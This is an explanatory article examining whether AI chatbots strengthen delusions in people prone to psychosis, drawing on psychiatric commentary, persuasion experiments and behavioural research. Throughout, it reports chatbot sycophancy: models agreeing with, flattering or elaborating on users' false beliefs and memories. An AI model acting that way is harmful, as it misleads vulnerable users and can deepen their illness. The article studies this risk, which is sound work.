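# Conversational AI and the reinforcement of delusional beliefs in psychosis

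## Delusions, chatbots and the argument to be tested

An AI-associated delusion is a delusion that appears or worsens while a person is using an AI chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, whether or not the chatbot caused it. Newspapers usually call this "AI psychosis". Since mid-2025 they have published many accounts of people who came to believe, over weeks of conversation, that a chatbot was conscious, loved them back or had shown them a hidden truth about the world. Psychiatrists had begun to discuss the possibility two years earlier. Several have proposed that chatbots can strengthen a delusion in ways that older media cannot, through a combination of replying to the user, often agreeing, and coming to be treated by some users as a companion. Their concern therefore goes beyond false information, which books, broadcasts and websites also spread.

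### Delusions and psychosis

DSM-5, the diagnostic manual of the American Psychiatric Association, describes delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) compares this description with the one in ICD-11, the World Health Organization's manual, which adds that the beliefs are not normal in the person's culture. In ordinary clinical use, "delusion" also implies that the belief is false.

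Owen, an invented patient, is 23, works night shifts in a parcel depot and lives alone. In March he notices a clicking in the wall of his flat and wonders whether the couple upstairs are recording him. When his sister asks how sure he is, he says 30%. This figure is his conviction, which researchers usually ask people to rate from 0 to 100%. At 30% Owen has an attenuated delusion, an unusual belief that he still partly doubts. Such beliefs are common before a first psychotic episode. By June his sister has opened up the wall and shown him a loose pipe, but he has concluded that the couple removed the microphone before she came. He now rates his conviction at 95%, and his belief has become a delusion.

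If the couple really had complained to the landlord about Owen, and he had brooded on the complaint until he thought of little else, a clinician might instead call his belief an overvalued idea. Such an idea is a preoccupying belief that develops understandably from a person's history and that the person holds less rigidly than a delusion.

Psychosis is a broader state in which a person loses contact with reality, marked by delusions, hallucinations or disorganised thought. If Owen starts to hear the couple discussing him at night and stops going to work, and a hospital doctor diagnoses a psychotic disorder for the first time, he is in first-episode psychosis. Mania is a state of elated or irritable mood with racing thoughts, high energy and often little sleep. It can also bring delusions, typically grandiose ones, so a manic Owen would be more likely to believe that he had worked out how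 to save the postal service.

Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, point out several weaknesses in these definitions. A delusion can lack any one of its classic marks (certainty, resistance to correction, impossibility), and the DSM-5 wording does not clearly separate delusions from superstition, religious experience or conspiracy theories. Both manuals also list the features of psychosis without defining it. Their tradition, the philosophical study of experience, treats psychosis as an estrangement from the world that people share, in which false beliefs are only the visible part.

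Chatbots make the DSM-5 definition harder to apply. It identifies a delusion by its resistance to conflicting evidence, and that resistance hasn't been tested in someone who has met mostly agreement. If Owen discusses the microphone only with a chatbot whose replies treat it as plausible, nobody can tell whether his belief is fixed or would change if he met conflicting evidence.

### What a chatbot does

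The chatbots in these accounts run on large language models, programs that developers train on vast quantities of text to predict which word, or piece of a word, comes next. When a user sends a message, the program processes the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies, and writes the next reply piece by piece. The model itself stays the same between messages, but its replies change because the conversation has grown. Many chatbots now also have a memory, which adds notes or passages from earlier conversations to the input. If Owen mentions the microphone on Monday and asks about his insomnia on Thursday, the answer may bring up the microphone. Training on people's ratings has also made many models tend to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes their replies less accurate, which researchers call sycophancy.

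### Østergaard's prediction

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University in Denmark, published the first warning in August 2023 in an editorial in the journal *Schizophrenia Bulletin*. He had no cases to report, but he had tried chatbots himself and, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, had a "gut feeling" that they could be risky for people prone to delusions.

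Østergaard's main reason was that the exchange is so lifelike that users easily feel there is a person at the other end, while knowing there is none. This cognitive dissonance, the strain of holding two conflicting ideas at once, might "fuel delusions in those with increased propensity toward psychosis" (quoted in The Week's *ChatGPT psychosis*). He also thought that the obscurity of the technology left room for suspicion. Dolan (2025), in *ChatGPT psychosis*, recounts two examples Østergaard invented to illustrate the risk: a user who believes a foreign intelligence agency is spying on him through the chatbot, and another who believes he and ChatGPT have devised a plan to save the planet.

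An obvious objection to the dissonance idea is that enormous numbers of people talk to chatbots, know what they are and show no strain. The review *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* explains that people readily apply social habits to things they know are machines. A later essay, *Speaking to no one*, accepts that most users manage the contradiction without trouble, but suggests that it becomes hard to bear for those who are isolated or in distress. Some of them may resolve it by deciding that the chatbot is conscious but suppressed or held back. This would explain delusions about a conscious chatbot better than it would explain Owen's microphone.

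By the time Østergaard returned to the subject in August 2025, he had received informal accounts from users, relatives and journalists of long chat sessions in which odd ideas had become convictions. Dolan reports that monthly views of the 2023 editorial rose from about 100 to more than 1,300 between May and June 2025, as press coverage grew and after OpenAI had released an unusually flattering version of its GPT-4o model. Those figures reflect interest in the idea but don't measure how often chatbots reinforce delusions.

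His explanation had also changed its emphasis. In an editorial on mania, Østergaard (2025) summarises the newer version, in which a person prone to psychosis mentions a slightly improbable thought, the chatbot confirms it, and over many such exchanges the person's thinking moves further from reality. Under the earlier explanation, the strain of talking to something that seems to be a person could unsettle Owen even if the chatbot always contradicted him, whereas the newer one applies only if the chatbot confirms what he says.

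"Personally, I'm quite certain that there is a causal relationship," Østergaard told his university, but he added that his opinion was uninteresting until somebody tested it. He asked for case reports from clinicians, interviews with patients, and experiments, including some that would vary how readily a chatbot agrees.

### Why "AI psychosis" is not a diagnosis

Neither DSM-5 nor ICD-11 contains a diagnosis of "AI psychosis", and many clinicians would prefer not to add one. Au Yeung and colleagues note that the reported cases consist mostly of delusions, with few hallucinations and little disordered thought, which makes "psychosis" too broad a term. The public also uses the phrase for mania without psychotic symptoms and for intense attachment to a chatbot. The phrase suggests that the chatbot caused the illness, which anecdotes and single case reports cannot establish.

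Nielsen and Osler argue that a definition offered by Au Yeung's group in 2025 is too broad. It covered the onset or worsening of psychological or psychiatric symptoms after intense or prolonged use of AI, so it would include a person with an anxiety disorder who worried more and slept worse. Grouping patients by what they believe works no better. A conviction that the neighbours are spying occurs in schizophrenia, delusional disorder and Alzheimer's disease, which may need different treatment, and a conviction about a chatbot could likewise belong to several disorders. At worst, they say, the term "AI-induced psychosis" is like "job loss psychosis", since a job loss may well contribute to a breakdown but nobody names the illness after it. Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, also see a familiar illness in contemporary form, although they think that interactive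 media make the problem more serious.

The case for the label is practical. A recognised name would prompt clinicians to ask new patients about chatbots, give researchers common criteria for counting cases and put pressure on companies. Au Yeung and colleagues point to gaming disorder, whose inclusion in ICD-11 drew attention to problem gaming. Nielsen and Osler accept that a striking phrase is politically useful. Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions*, use "AI psychosis" as a descriptive label and say they are not proposing a new syndrome. By August 2026 Au Yeung and colleagues themselves preferred "AI-associated psychosis" for the clinical phenomenon, because it describes an association without asserting a cause.

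"AI-associated delusion" fits the reported cases even more closely, as long as the term stays neutral about the chatbot's role. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, reserve it for false beliefs that a person and a chatbot have "actively co-constructed" over sustained use. This definition includes the suspected mechanism, so a study that used it to select patients could hardly find that the chatbot had made no difference.

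### About AI, strengthened by AI, started by AI

Arguments about the name often hide a disagreement about which of three claims is at issue. The weakest is that a delusion is *about* AI. Machines have appeared in delusions for as long as psychiatry has kept records. In 1810 the London patient James Tilly Matthews was describing an "air loom" that influenced him from a distance. The review *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* mentions recent patients who felt that social media platforms or smartphones were reading their thoughts or choosing posts to harass them. Owen could become certain that the couple upstairs analyse their recordings with ChatGPT even if he had never opened it himself. The subject of a delusion comes from the world around the patient and reveals little about what caused the delusion.

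AI has *strengthened* a delusion if the person's conviction is higher than it would have been without the chatbot. Suppose that Owen talked to a chatbot every night between March and June, while his conviction rose from 30% to 95%. The rise is consistent with the chatbot having strengthened his delusion but does not prove it, because delusions also harden as an illness progresses. The influence could also run the other way. Nielsen and Osler raise the possibility that people who are already vulnerable seek out more intense conversations with chatbots.

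The strongest claim is that AI *started* the delusion in somebody who would otherwise have stayed well. Nielsen and Osler doubt this because, with so many users, they would expect clinics to be seeing far more cases. This is a fair argument against a common effect, but a rare effect could be real and still go unnoticed among other first episodes of psychosis.

It can be hard to tell whether a chatbot strengthened a delusion or started it. Augustin and colleagues report a typology by other researchers in which a chatbot may be the object of a delusion, an amplifier of existing symptoms, a catalyst of new ones, or a coauthor that supplies material for the story. If conversation raised Owen's confidence from 30% to 95%, it amplified a belief he already had. But his hospital notes, which begin in June, would show a young man with no psychiatric history who fell ill while using a chatbot.

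### The argument

What psychiatrists have mainly proposed is the middle claim, that chatbots strengthen delusions, and their reasons fit together. "Books and films do not converse," write Carlbring and Andersson. Hudon and Stip stress that a chatbot gives continuous feedback contingent on what the user says, and that lonely people who rely on it for company may lose the contact with others that would have corrected them. Add Østergaard's point about agreement, and the result is an argument with four premises:

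1. A chatbot's replies depend on what the user says. The content of passive media, such as books, radio and television, does not.
2. The replies a person receives can change how often he voices a delusion or how firmly he holds it.
3. Replies count for more when they come from a trusted companion and few other people are around.
4. Chatbots tend to agree with delusional statements.

Therefore, conversation with a chatbot can strengthen a delusion in a way that passive media cannot.

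The conclusion describes a way chatbots could reinforce a delusion, without specifying how large the effect is. Owen might read a book about surveillance and become surer of his microphone, but the book's text stays the same after his sister finds a loose pipe, whereas a chatbot can produce an explanation for the pipe. The argument fails without the premise that chatbots tend to agree, since replies that depend on the user could as easily talk him out of a belief. Trust and isolation matter less to the argument because they only enlarge an existing effect. Au Yeung and colleagues make the stronger claim that user and chatbot influence each other turn by turn, which would need separate evidence.

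Unlike books, chatbots reply to the individual, but this difference may not matter. If reading a text changed people's minds as much as encountering the same points in conversation, replying to the individual would add no persuasive effect. Search engines and social media feeds also respond to what a user does, which makes the contrast between chatbots and other media less clear.

The premise about the effect of replies combines how often a person talks about a delusion with how firmly they believe it, and one can change without the other. In learning theory, reinforcement is a consequence that makes the behaviour before it more frequent, and the behaviour here is talk. Owen might mention the microphone more often to a listener who shows interest while his conviction stays the same. Evidence that replies change only the talk would undermine the argument's main point. The definition of a delusion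 gives another reason for doubt, since a belief that persists despite contrary evidence may be just as unaffected by support. Conviction that is already at 95% also has little room to rise. An effect on conviction should be easiest to find at 30%, so finding none there would be strong evidence against the premise.

The premise about companionship would be false if agreement from a stranger influenced people as much as agreement from a friend, or if isolated users were no more susceptible than sociable ones. Companionship might even have the opposite effect if it relieves the loneliness and fear that contribute to suspicion.

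Companies revise their chatbots every few months, so one model can tend to agree with users while its successor does not. Tests would count against the premise that chatbots tend to agree if realistic delusional statements mostly drew doubt or a suggestion to seek help, in long conversations as well as short ones. These tests have to distinguish sympathy from agreement. "That sounds frightening" acknowledges Owen's fear without confirming that the microphone exists, whereas "you are right to be careful what you say at home" implies that it does.

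## How conversation differs from broadcasts, search and social media

People with psychosis found messages in radio and television programmes for decades before machines could reply to them in words. Their cases show how media that cannot reply can affect a delusion, so they are the natural comparison for the argument's first premise, that a chatbot's replies depend on what the user says while the content of passive media does not.

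### Machines and broadcasts in delusions

The air loom imagined by James Tilly Matthews drew on the newest science of 1810. *Psycho Machine*, an essay on the history of such delusions, describes it as a combination of levers, pipes, valves, batteries and gas cylinders, from a time when magical and religious delusions were gradually receding. An imagined apparatus of this kind is usually called an "influencing machine", after the Viennese psychoanalyst Viktor Tausk's paper *The Origin of the Influencing Machine in Schizophrenia* (1919). An encyclopedia entry on the paper, *On the Origin of the 'Influencing Machine' in Schizophrenia*, recounts its central case, in which Miss Natalija A. told Tausk that a suitor she had rejected was secretly operating a machine to influence her. Patients with such delusions used technical-sounding language but were vague about how the machines worked.

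With broadcasting, a listener could also believe that a programme contained a message meant only for them. Psychiatrists call this a delusion of reference, the belief that a neutral event has a special meaning for oneself. Carlbring and Andersson point out that patients in different decades have perceived such messages in radio, television and online platforms.

People with the Truman Show delusion believe that cameras are filming their lives for an audience. Joel Gold and Ian Gold described five patients with this belief in 2012. The review *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* reports that all five referred to *The Truman Show*, the 1998 film in which a man discovers that his whole life is a television show. *‘The algorithm is hacked’* (Burns, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 patients at a day programme for psychotic disorders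 in Los Angeles had some version of this belief. One man thought that his "real" parents had replaced the lamps in his home with "camera lamps".

### Did new media change more than the theme?

A new medium could change the content of delusions, how many people have them, or how firmly people hold them. Nearly all the historical evidence concerns their content.

Škodlar, Dernovšek and Kocmur (2008), in *Psychopathology of Schizophrenia in Ljubljana (Slovenia) From 1881 To 2000*, studied the records of 120 patients admitted to the city's psychiatric hospital with schizophrenia for the first time, chosen at random, ten from each decade (Mind Hacks, *In the age of paranoia, my MTV wants me*, 2008). Delusions of outside influence and control and delusions with technical themes became clearly more common after radio spread in the 1920s and television in the 1950s. Because the study sampled a fixed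 number of patients per decade, it could not have detected a rise in how many people fell ill.

The Ljubljana records also reflect the habits of the doctors who wrote them. "First-rank symptoms", a set of experiences that the German psychiatrist Kurt Schneider considered characteristic of schizophrenia, increased strikingly in the records after his ideas spread in the 1950s. This was probably because doctors had begun to ask about these symptoms, rather than because patients had changed. The symptoms include the feeling that an outside force controls one's thoughts or movements, which is very close to the delusions of influence that seemed to follow the arrival of television. Some of the apparent effect of television may therefore be due to the change in what doctors asked.

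Burns and colleagues had the same difficulty with more recent records, the notes of 228 adults who attended the Los Angeles programme between 2016 and 2024. Of the 201 with delusions, 104 mentioned the internet or other new technology. The odds of a technology delusion rose by about 15% with each year of admission, but the trend is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval runs from 1% to 31%. The published table of patients' characteristics lists only 77 people with technology delusions, with no explanation of the difference from 104. Burns and colleagues suggest that staff may have asked about technology more often as they became aware of the subject.

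People can have delusions about a medium they have never used. The review of technology-themed delusions cites several reports of patients with internet delusions who had heard of the internet but had never used it or a computer. This fits the usual psychiatric view that a few old themes, such as surveillance, control and persecution, recur in the vocabulary of each period. The review acknowledges that this view is hard to refute, since any new technological delusion can count as confirmation.

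There are a few hints of a larger effect. An Israeli team described three people with no psychiatric history, all lonely and inexperienced with the technology, who developed psychosis in connection with internet use. Several of the Los Angeles patients felt that disturbing thoughts increased when they checked social media, including a woman whose mind went into "overdrive". But three cases cannot show that the internet made psychosis more common, and a patient who feels worse while looking at Instagram may have opened it because she already felt worse. Nobody appears to have measured how firmly patients held their delusions before and after a new medium arrived. The records therefore show that older media supplied themes for delusions, but not whether they also made delusions more frequent or firmer.

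In Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist who co-wrote *An Echo Chamber of One*, links the usual themes of chatbot-related delusions (hidden truths, conscious machines and romance) to long-standing types of delusion, but he thinks chatbots' responsiveness has shaped and reinforced them. If he is right, chatbots contribute to delusions in a way that radio could not, because radio did not respond to its listeners.

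### When the answer really is an answer

Suppose Owen had spent the spring watching television. One evening the newsreader advises residents to report anything unusual, and Owen mistakes this for a reply to his question about the microphone. She would have read the same sentence if his set had been off. The match is a coincidence that he has to notice while ignoring hundreds of other sentences that match nothing. His sister, watching the same bulletin in her own flat, can tell him that she heard it too.

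When someone types a question into a chatbot, the reply is contingent, meaning that its content depends on what the person has just said. A user who thinks the chatbot is answering him is therefore correct, whereas a viewer who thinks a newsreader is answering him has a delusion of reference.

Owen can still draw false conclusions from the chatbot's reply. He may decide that the chatbot knows something about his flat, or that somebody has arranged for it to warn him. But nobody can correct him in the usual way, by pointing out that the programme goes out to everybody. If his sister asks the same chatbot her own question, she will get a different answer, and Owen can reply that she asked it the wrong way.

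Contingency also means that Owen doesn't have to rely on luck to find relevant material. A television viewer may wait days for another sentence that seems to fit his belief, but each chatbot reply is at least about the subject of the message before it. Owen therefore gets a steady supply of material for or against his belief.

### Search engines, feeds and forums

Conversation differs most clearly from books and broadcasts, but few people now use only those. The table below compares the main media as people ordinarily use them. Products vary, and the chatbot entries depend heavily on the model and its settings.

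| Medium | Contingent reply | Personal tailoring | Agreement with the user | Memory of the user | Availability | Chance of meeting dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book | None | None | Fixed by the text | None | Any time | Depends on the reader's choice of books |
| Broadcast | None, apart from phone-ins | None | Fixed by the programme | None | By schedule or on demand | Moderate, since viewers meet views they did not choose |
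| Search engine | Yes, to a query, with existing pages | Some, from location and history | Often follows the wording of the query | Past searches | Any time | Fairly high, since results come from many authors |
| Recommendation feed | To clicks and viewing time more than to statements | High | More of whatever held the user's attention | Long record of behaviour | Any time, without end | Varies, and often falls as the feed narrows |
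| Forum | Yes, from other people | Replies address the user's post | High in groups built around a belief | Old posts and members' recollections | When members are online | Low among believers, higher elsewhere |
| Chatbot | Yes, to each message, within seconds | High | Often high, but varies by model | The conversation so far, sometimes earlier ones | Any time | Depends on the model, with no other people present |

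Recommendation feeds and forums are harder to distinguish from conversation because they also respond to users. In the Los Angeles sample, one patient thought that Instagram was "responding to her thoughts in real time", and another reported that YouTube messages would "pop up with my exact thought". Feeds cannot read thoughts, but they do select posts based on what a person has watched and clicked, so these patients were partly right, unlike a television viewer in 1960 with a similar belief. In UCLA Health's *Social media reinforces delusions. It’s making schizophrenia harder to treat*, a clinician agrees with patients who complain that "the algorithm is hacked", at least about how closely platforms follow them. The clinician also describes patients who became so absorbed in online conspiracy theories that they began to act on them.

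A feed differs from a chatbot mainly in what it can respond to and what it can offer. When Owen watches a video about hidden microphones to the end, the feed shows him another, but it doesn't respond to his argument that the couple removed the device before his sister came. It can only select from things people have already made, so it is unlikely to contain a video about his pipe. A chatbot can respond to the argument and write a paragraph about the pipe.

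Forums are closer still to conversation. Vaughan Bell and colleagues (2006), in *'Mind Control' Experiences on the Internet*, collected web pages whose owners described themselves as victims of mind control. Independent psychiatrists judged that the accounts reflected psychotic experiences, and the links between the pages showed that the writers formed a community. This posed a problem for psychiatric definitions of delusion, which exempt beliefs shared by a person's culture or subculture. Since then, people who believe that organised groups are stalking them, which they often call "gangstalking", have posted videos of their evidence on YouTube. The 2026 review treats these videos as social rather than clinical evidence, because nobody has diagnosed their makers.

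A member of such a group gets everything that the first premise attributes to chatbots. Others read his post, answer it and often agree with it. Their agreement may also count for more because they are real people. But they may take hours to reply, they tire of repetition, and they have their own theories. Somebody convinced that the secret services are behind everything has little patience for a story about a couple upstairs with a grudge. Owen would have to change his story to be closer to the group's to stay welcome. With a chatbot, he could keep every detail and would not have to compete for attention.

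Dominic Oliver, a psychosis researcher at the University of Oxford, contrasted chatbots with earlier media in the Guardian in March 2026, pointing out that a chatbot talks back to the user and tries to build a relationship. People on forums also talk back, so the relationship-building is more distinctive, if "tries" is taken to describe warm, attentive replies, whether or not the software has any such aim.

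The premise therefore holds for books and broadcasts, nearly by definition. It holds only by degree for feeds, forums and search engines, which respond more slowly, less specifically and less privately than a chatbot. It is not yet known whether a chatbot's reply affects beliefs more than the same material would on a page.

### Conversation against reading

The largest test is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with statements about a political issue on a percentage scale, talked to an AI model instructed to move them towards a particular position, and then rated the statements again. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. In two of the experiments, other participants instead read a 200-word persuasive message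 written by the same model.

Conversation was more persuasive than reading, by 2.94 percentage points (41%) with GPT-4o and 3.60 points (52%) with GPT-4.5. These figures imply that reading moved opinions by about 7 points and conversation by about 10. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained between 36% and 42% of the initial change.

However, nine minutes of conversation can hold far more material than 200 words, which weakens the comparison. Across persuasion strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of opinion change. At that rate, ten extra claims would produce a gap of about 3 points without any back-and-forth. This estimate is rough, because the figure comes from comparing strategies with one another, but it shows that the advantage of conversation need not come from the model responding to what people say. Giving the model personal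 information about the participant, such as age, politics or initial reasons, added only 0.43 points on average, though even without that information the model was still answering what people typed.

Havin and Kleinman (2025), in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, found no advantage for conversation over reading. They asked 200 Hebrew speakers five yes-or-no questions on Israeli policy, such as whether to tax food high in saturated fat. A quarter of the participants discussed the questions with a GPT-4 chatbot on Telegram, and another quarter read short paragraphs written by the same kind of model. The rest either discussed the questions with a person or read paragraphs written by people. Participants changed 19.2% of their answers after talking to the chatbot and 18.4% after reading the model's paragraphs. They changed 23.6% after talking to a person and 21.2% after reading human-written paragraphs.

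With 50 people in each group and only yes-or-no answers, this experiment could have detected a large effect of conversation but would easily have missed an effect of 3 points. Someone whose support for a tax falls from 80% to 70% still answers yes. Havin and Kleinman also asked people to rate their confidence from 1 to 10, which is closer to a psychiatrist's question about conviction. Confidence rose significantly after live conversation with the chatbot but not after reading its paragraphs. A significant rise in only one group does not establish a difference between the groups, and when they tested for that difference directly, the simpler model without it fitted better.

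The closest look at the question comes from research on conspiracy theories. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand showed that a conversation with an AI model could markedly reduce people's belief in a conspiracy theory they had named themselves. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) investigated which features of the conversation were responsible. Its second experiment included 903 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each described the theory and their reasons for believing it, then rated their confidence in a summary from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned them to a conversation with GPT-5.2 about the theory, a single message from it about the theory, or a conversation about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs.

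Average belief fell by 14.6 points after the full conversation, 11.8 after the single message and 1.4 after the unrelated chat. Costello and colleagues estimate that the single message had 79% of the conversation's effect, with a plausible range from 58% to just over 100%. They conclude that dialogue isn't necessary for a large effect, although it may increase the effect.

This result counts against the idea that people must go back and forth with a chatbot for their beliefs to change. But the model wrote even the single message after reading what the participant believed and why, so the experiment compared one tailored reply with several. No participant read a general article debunking the theory, which would have been the equivalent of a book. The experiment therefore did not test whether answering a person's own reasons works better than writing for a general audience.

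The results of the three studies are closer than their conclusions suggest. Costello and colleagues estimated that continuing the conversation added 2.8 points out of 100, almost the same as the 2.9 Hackenburg and colleagues found for GPT-4o. The difference fell just short of statistical significance in the conspiracy experiment, while Hackenburg and colleagues had enough participants to be sure of theirs. The simplest reading is that a single conversation persuades slightly more than a written message, by about 3 points, and that some or all of this difference arises because the conversation contains more content.

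### Why the AI dialogues reduced conspiracy beliefs

The first experiment in *Just the Facts*, with 1,290 participants, altered the conversation one feature at a time. In the standard version, belief fell by 10.9 points. It fell by about as much when researchers told participants in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, or instructed the model to inform people instead of persuading them. Halving the length of the replies did not detectably weaken the effect. The effect was clearly weaker only when the model had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, in which case belief fell by 3.8 points.

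These comparisons could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, so a friendly tone may still have contributed a little. People who trusted AI more changed their minds more, by about 2 points for each step on a seven-point scale of trust, but those with little trust still moved by more than 10 points. Belief fell even among people who had been most certain at the start and those who called the theory very important to their worldview. In the standard version, about one in six people who had leaned towards believing the theory ended up leaning against it.

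This suggests how a chatbot's replies might strengthen a delusion. In these experiments, chatbots persuaded people by giving them relevant reasons, whereas Østergaard's original concern was that a chatbot feels like a person, and many accounts of AI-associated delusions emphasize flattery and warmth. If reasons are also what persuades people when a chatbot supports a false belief, telling Owen "you are very perceptive" should strengthen his conviction less than giving him three plausible ways a microphone could be too small to notice. The reasons wouldn't have to be true. In the political experiments, the training methods and prompts that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

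### Interviews and internet searches

An older experiment tested the opposite case, in which a chatbot confirms something false. For *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews*, Chan and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent security video of a robbery and then questioned most of them about it. Some questions were misleading, such as those implying that the robbers had come by car. The questions came from a written survey, a chatbot with a fixed script, or a chatbot running on a language model, which confirmed participants' mistaken answers and elaborated on them. A control group answered no such questions.

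The language-model chatbot produced 1.7 times as many false memories as the survey and over three times as many as the control condition. A week later, there were as many false memories as before. The survey and the chatbot asked about the same events, but only the chatbot responded to each answer. The experiment is therefore a better test of whether it matters that replies depend on what a person says than a comparison between a conversation and a short essay, although it cannot separate the effect of replying from the effect of agreeing. The model is now several generations old. The participants also had no stake in whether there had been a car, whereas people may defend a belief about their neighbours much harder.

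*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* notes that people in a first episode of psychosis often use search engines to look up terms connected with their delusional perceptions, and that chatbots can now take over this role. Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, randomly assigned British participants to research political issues with an AI model or with an ordinary internet search. Across trials with 2,858 people, both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, and the changes were about the same size in each group.

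For ordinary questions, then, conversation is not especially likely to mislead or inform people. The result is reassuring about information but less so about delusions, because participants were asking questions that good sources could answer and had no false belief for the models to agree with. A search for "signs of hidden microphone in wall" returns pages by electricians, shops and worried strangers, some of whom will mention pipes as a possible explanation. Owen has to choose among these pages, whereas a chatbot combines such material into one answer, with a slant that depends on the model and on how he phrased the question.

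One month-long study suggests that people may also become worse at judging news for themselves. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, had 67 participants judge whether news items were real, discuss them with an AI model and then judge new items alone. Accuracy improved by 21% with the AI's help, but by the fourth week, unaided accuracy on new items was 15.3% lower than at the start. The study is small, and boredom after a month of judging such items may explain part of the decline. If the decline is real, someone who relies on a chatbot to check his suspicions could become less able to tell when the chatbot is wrong.

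### From persuasion experiments to delusions

None of these studies recruited people because they had psychosis. The conspiracy believers come closest, with an average initial confidence of about 81 out of 100, but a conspiracy theory differs from a delusion in that many other people share it and it concerns public events that a language model's training data covers extensively. The model's only information about the wall of Owen's flat is what he tells it. It can't produce a document that proves him wrong, and most of the facts it could offer, such as the size of modern microphones or the noises that pipes make, are general ones that he can fit into either story. A method that works by supplying specific counterevidence should therefore be weaker here. The lack of information also limits how much real support a chatbot could give him, though it could still make some up.

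In most of the experiments, the models also had instructions to persuade, which an ordinary chatbot does not. Instructing the model to inform instead worked just as well against conspiracy theories, but it still had to present counterarguments. A commercial chatbot with no such instruction may follow the user's lead, and the user may have started the conversation hoping for confirmation.

The comparison is also harder because the political conversations took nine minutes, whereas the people in the press accounts talked to chatbots for weeks. A 3-point advantage from a single conversation would not matter clinically by itself. It is unknown whether such effects add up over repeated conversations, level off after the first few or fade between them. The effect cannot simply be multiplied by the number of conversations, because the scale ends at 100.

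Most of these experiments also measured how much people changed their views when a model argued against them or for a position they didn't yet hold. A chatbot that strengthens a delusion instead agrees with what the person already thinks. Havin and Kleinman provide a little evidence about agreement, since their chatbot's opinions were random and sometimes matched the participant's. After a match, people tended to keep their answers, especially in live conversation. But people can keep an answer without holding it more firmly, so experiments with chatbots that agree on purpose give better evidence about whether agreement strengthens a belief.

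In the conspiracy experiments, conversational AI lowered false beliefs by 10 to 15 points in a single sitting. It did so by answering people's own reasons, the same feature that is thought to make it dangerous in the psychiatric argument. Replies that respond to what a person says can therefore strengthen or weaken a belief. For Owen, the effect would depend on whether the replies supported the microphone or the pipe, and on whether a belief like his responds to replies at all.

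## Whether attention and approval reinforce delusional talk

From about 1960 to the mid-1970s, psychologists in North American mental hospitals tried to change how much patients talked about their delusions by changing how staff responded. Their experiments are the most direct evidence that replies can change how often a person voices a delusion, which is one half of the argument's second premise. They provide much less evidence about whether replies change how firmly the person believes it.

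The experiments are based on operant conditioning, the theory that the consequences of a behaviour affect how often a person or animal repeats it. The strict sense of "reinforcement" comes from this theory.

### Reinforcement in a conversation

Positive reinforcement makes a behaviour more frequent by adding something after it, and negative reinforcement does so by removing something unpleasant. If Owen talks about the microphone more often because his sister puts down her phone to listen, her attention has positively reinforced his talk. If he asks her whether anyone is watching him, feels calmer when she says no, and asks again the next time he is afraid, the relief has negatively reinforced his asking. Negative reinforcement differs from punishment, which makes a behaviour less frequent.

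Extinction is the decline of a behaviour once its reinforcer stops. If Owen's sister changes the subject whenever he mentions the microphone, he should mention it less, though he may try harder at first. A reinforcement schedule is continuous if the reinforcer follows the behaviour every time, as when she always listens, and intermittent if it follows only some of the time, as when she listens only when she isn't too tired.

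Lincoln, Riehle and colleagues (2017), in *Using Functional Analysis as a Framework to Guide Individualized Treatment*, summarise the usual rules for how consequences shape behaviour. Regular consequences work better for teaching a new behaviour and sporadic ones for maintaining it. Immediate consequences generally have more effect than delayed ones. The effect also depends on what the consequence means to the person and how much of it they have had lately. An hour of attention should be a stronger reinforcer for Owen, who lives alone, than for someone who has been with friends all day.

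Many of these rules come from experiments with animals, and adult humans follow them less closely. Chadwick (1989), in *The measurement and modification of delusional behaviour*, reviews experiments in which only the first response after a fixed interval earned a reward. Animals typically pause after each reward, then respond faster and faster as the next one approaches. Adults tend either to respond quickly throughout or to respond once or twice at the end, and they can keep an old pattern for many sessions after the schedule changes. Infants too young to speak respond like the animals. Adults probably put into words a rule about what earns the reward, then follow it even when it no longer applies. If Owen decides that a chatbot knows something about his flat, he may keep asking about it through weeks of dull replies, which a simple theory of rewards would not predict.

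### Experiments on delusional speech

In 1960 Rickard, Dignam and Horner published an experiment with one long-term patient. The therapist showed interest while the man talked rationally and withdrew it when he talked about his delusions, and his rational talk increased.

Four years later, Ayllon and Haughton showed that staff could increase delusional talk as well as reduce it. One of their three patients, a woman with schizophrenia, often spoke of herself as a queen. Nurses first responded to these remarks with attention and small rewards and ignored her ordinary conversation, and her delusional talk became more frequent. When the nurses did the reverse, it became less frequent. The other two patients constantly complained of physical ailments, and the nurses changed the frequency of those complaints in the same way.

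The experiment with the patient who said she was a queen is the closest to what psychiatrists fear from chatbots, because it increased delusional talk in someone who was already ill. The nurses did not have to agree with her to have this effect. A chatbot that responded with curiosity but never agreed might therefore also increase a user's delusional talk.

Wincze, Leitenberg and Agras (1972), in *The Effects of Token Reinforcement and Feedback on the Delusional Verbal Behavior*, compared token rewards with corrective feedback in ten patients with paranoid schizophrenia. Patients in token programmes can exchange the tokens for goods or privileges. Feedback reduced the percentage of delusional talk about half the time, and at least three patients reacted badly to it. Tokens worked more consistently, reducing delusional talk in seven of the nine patients who received them.

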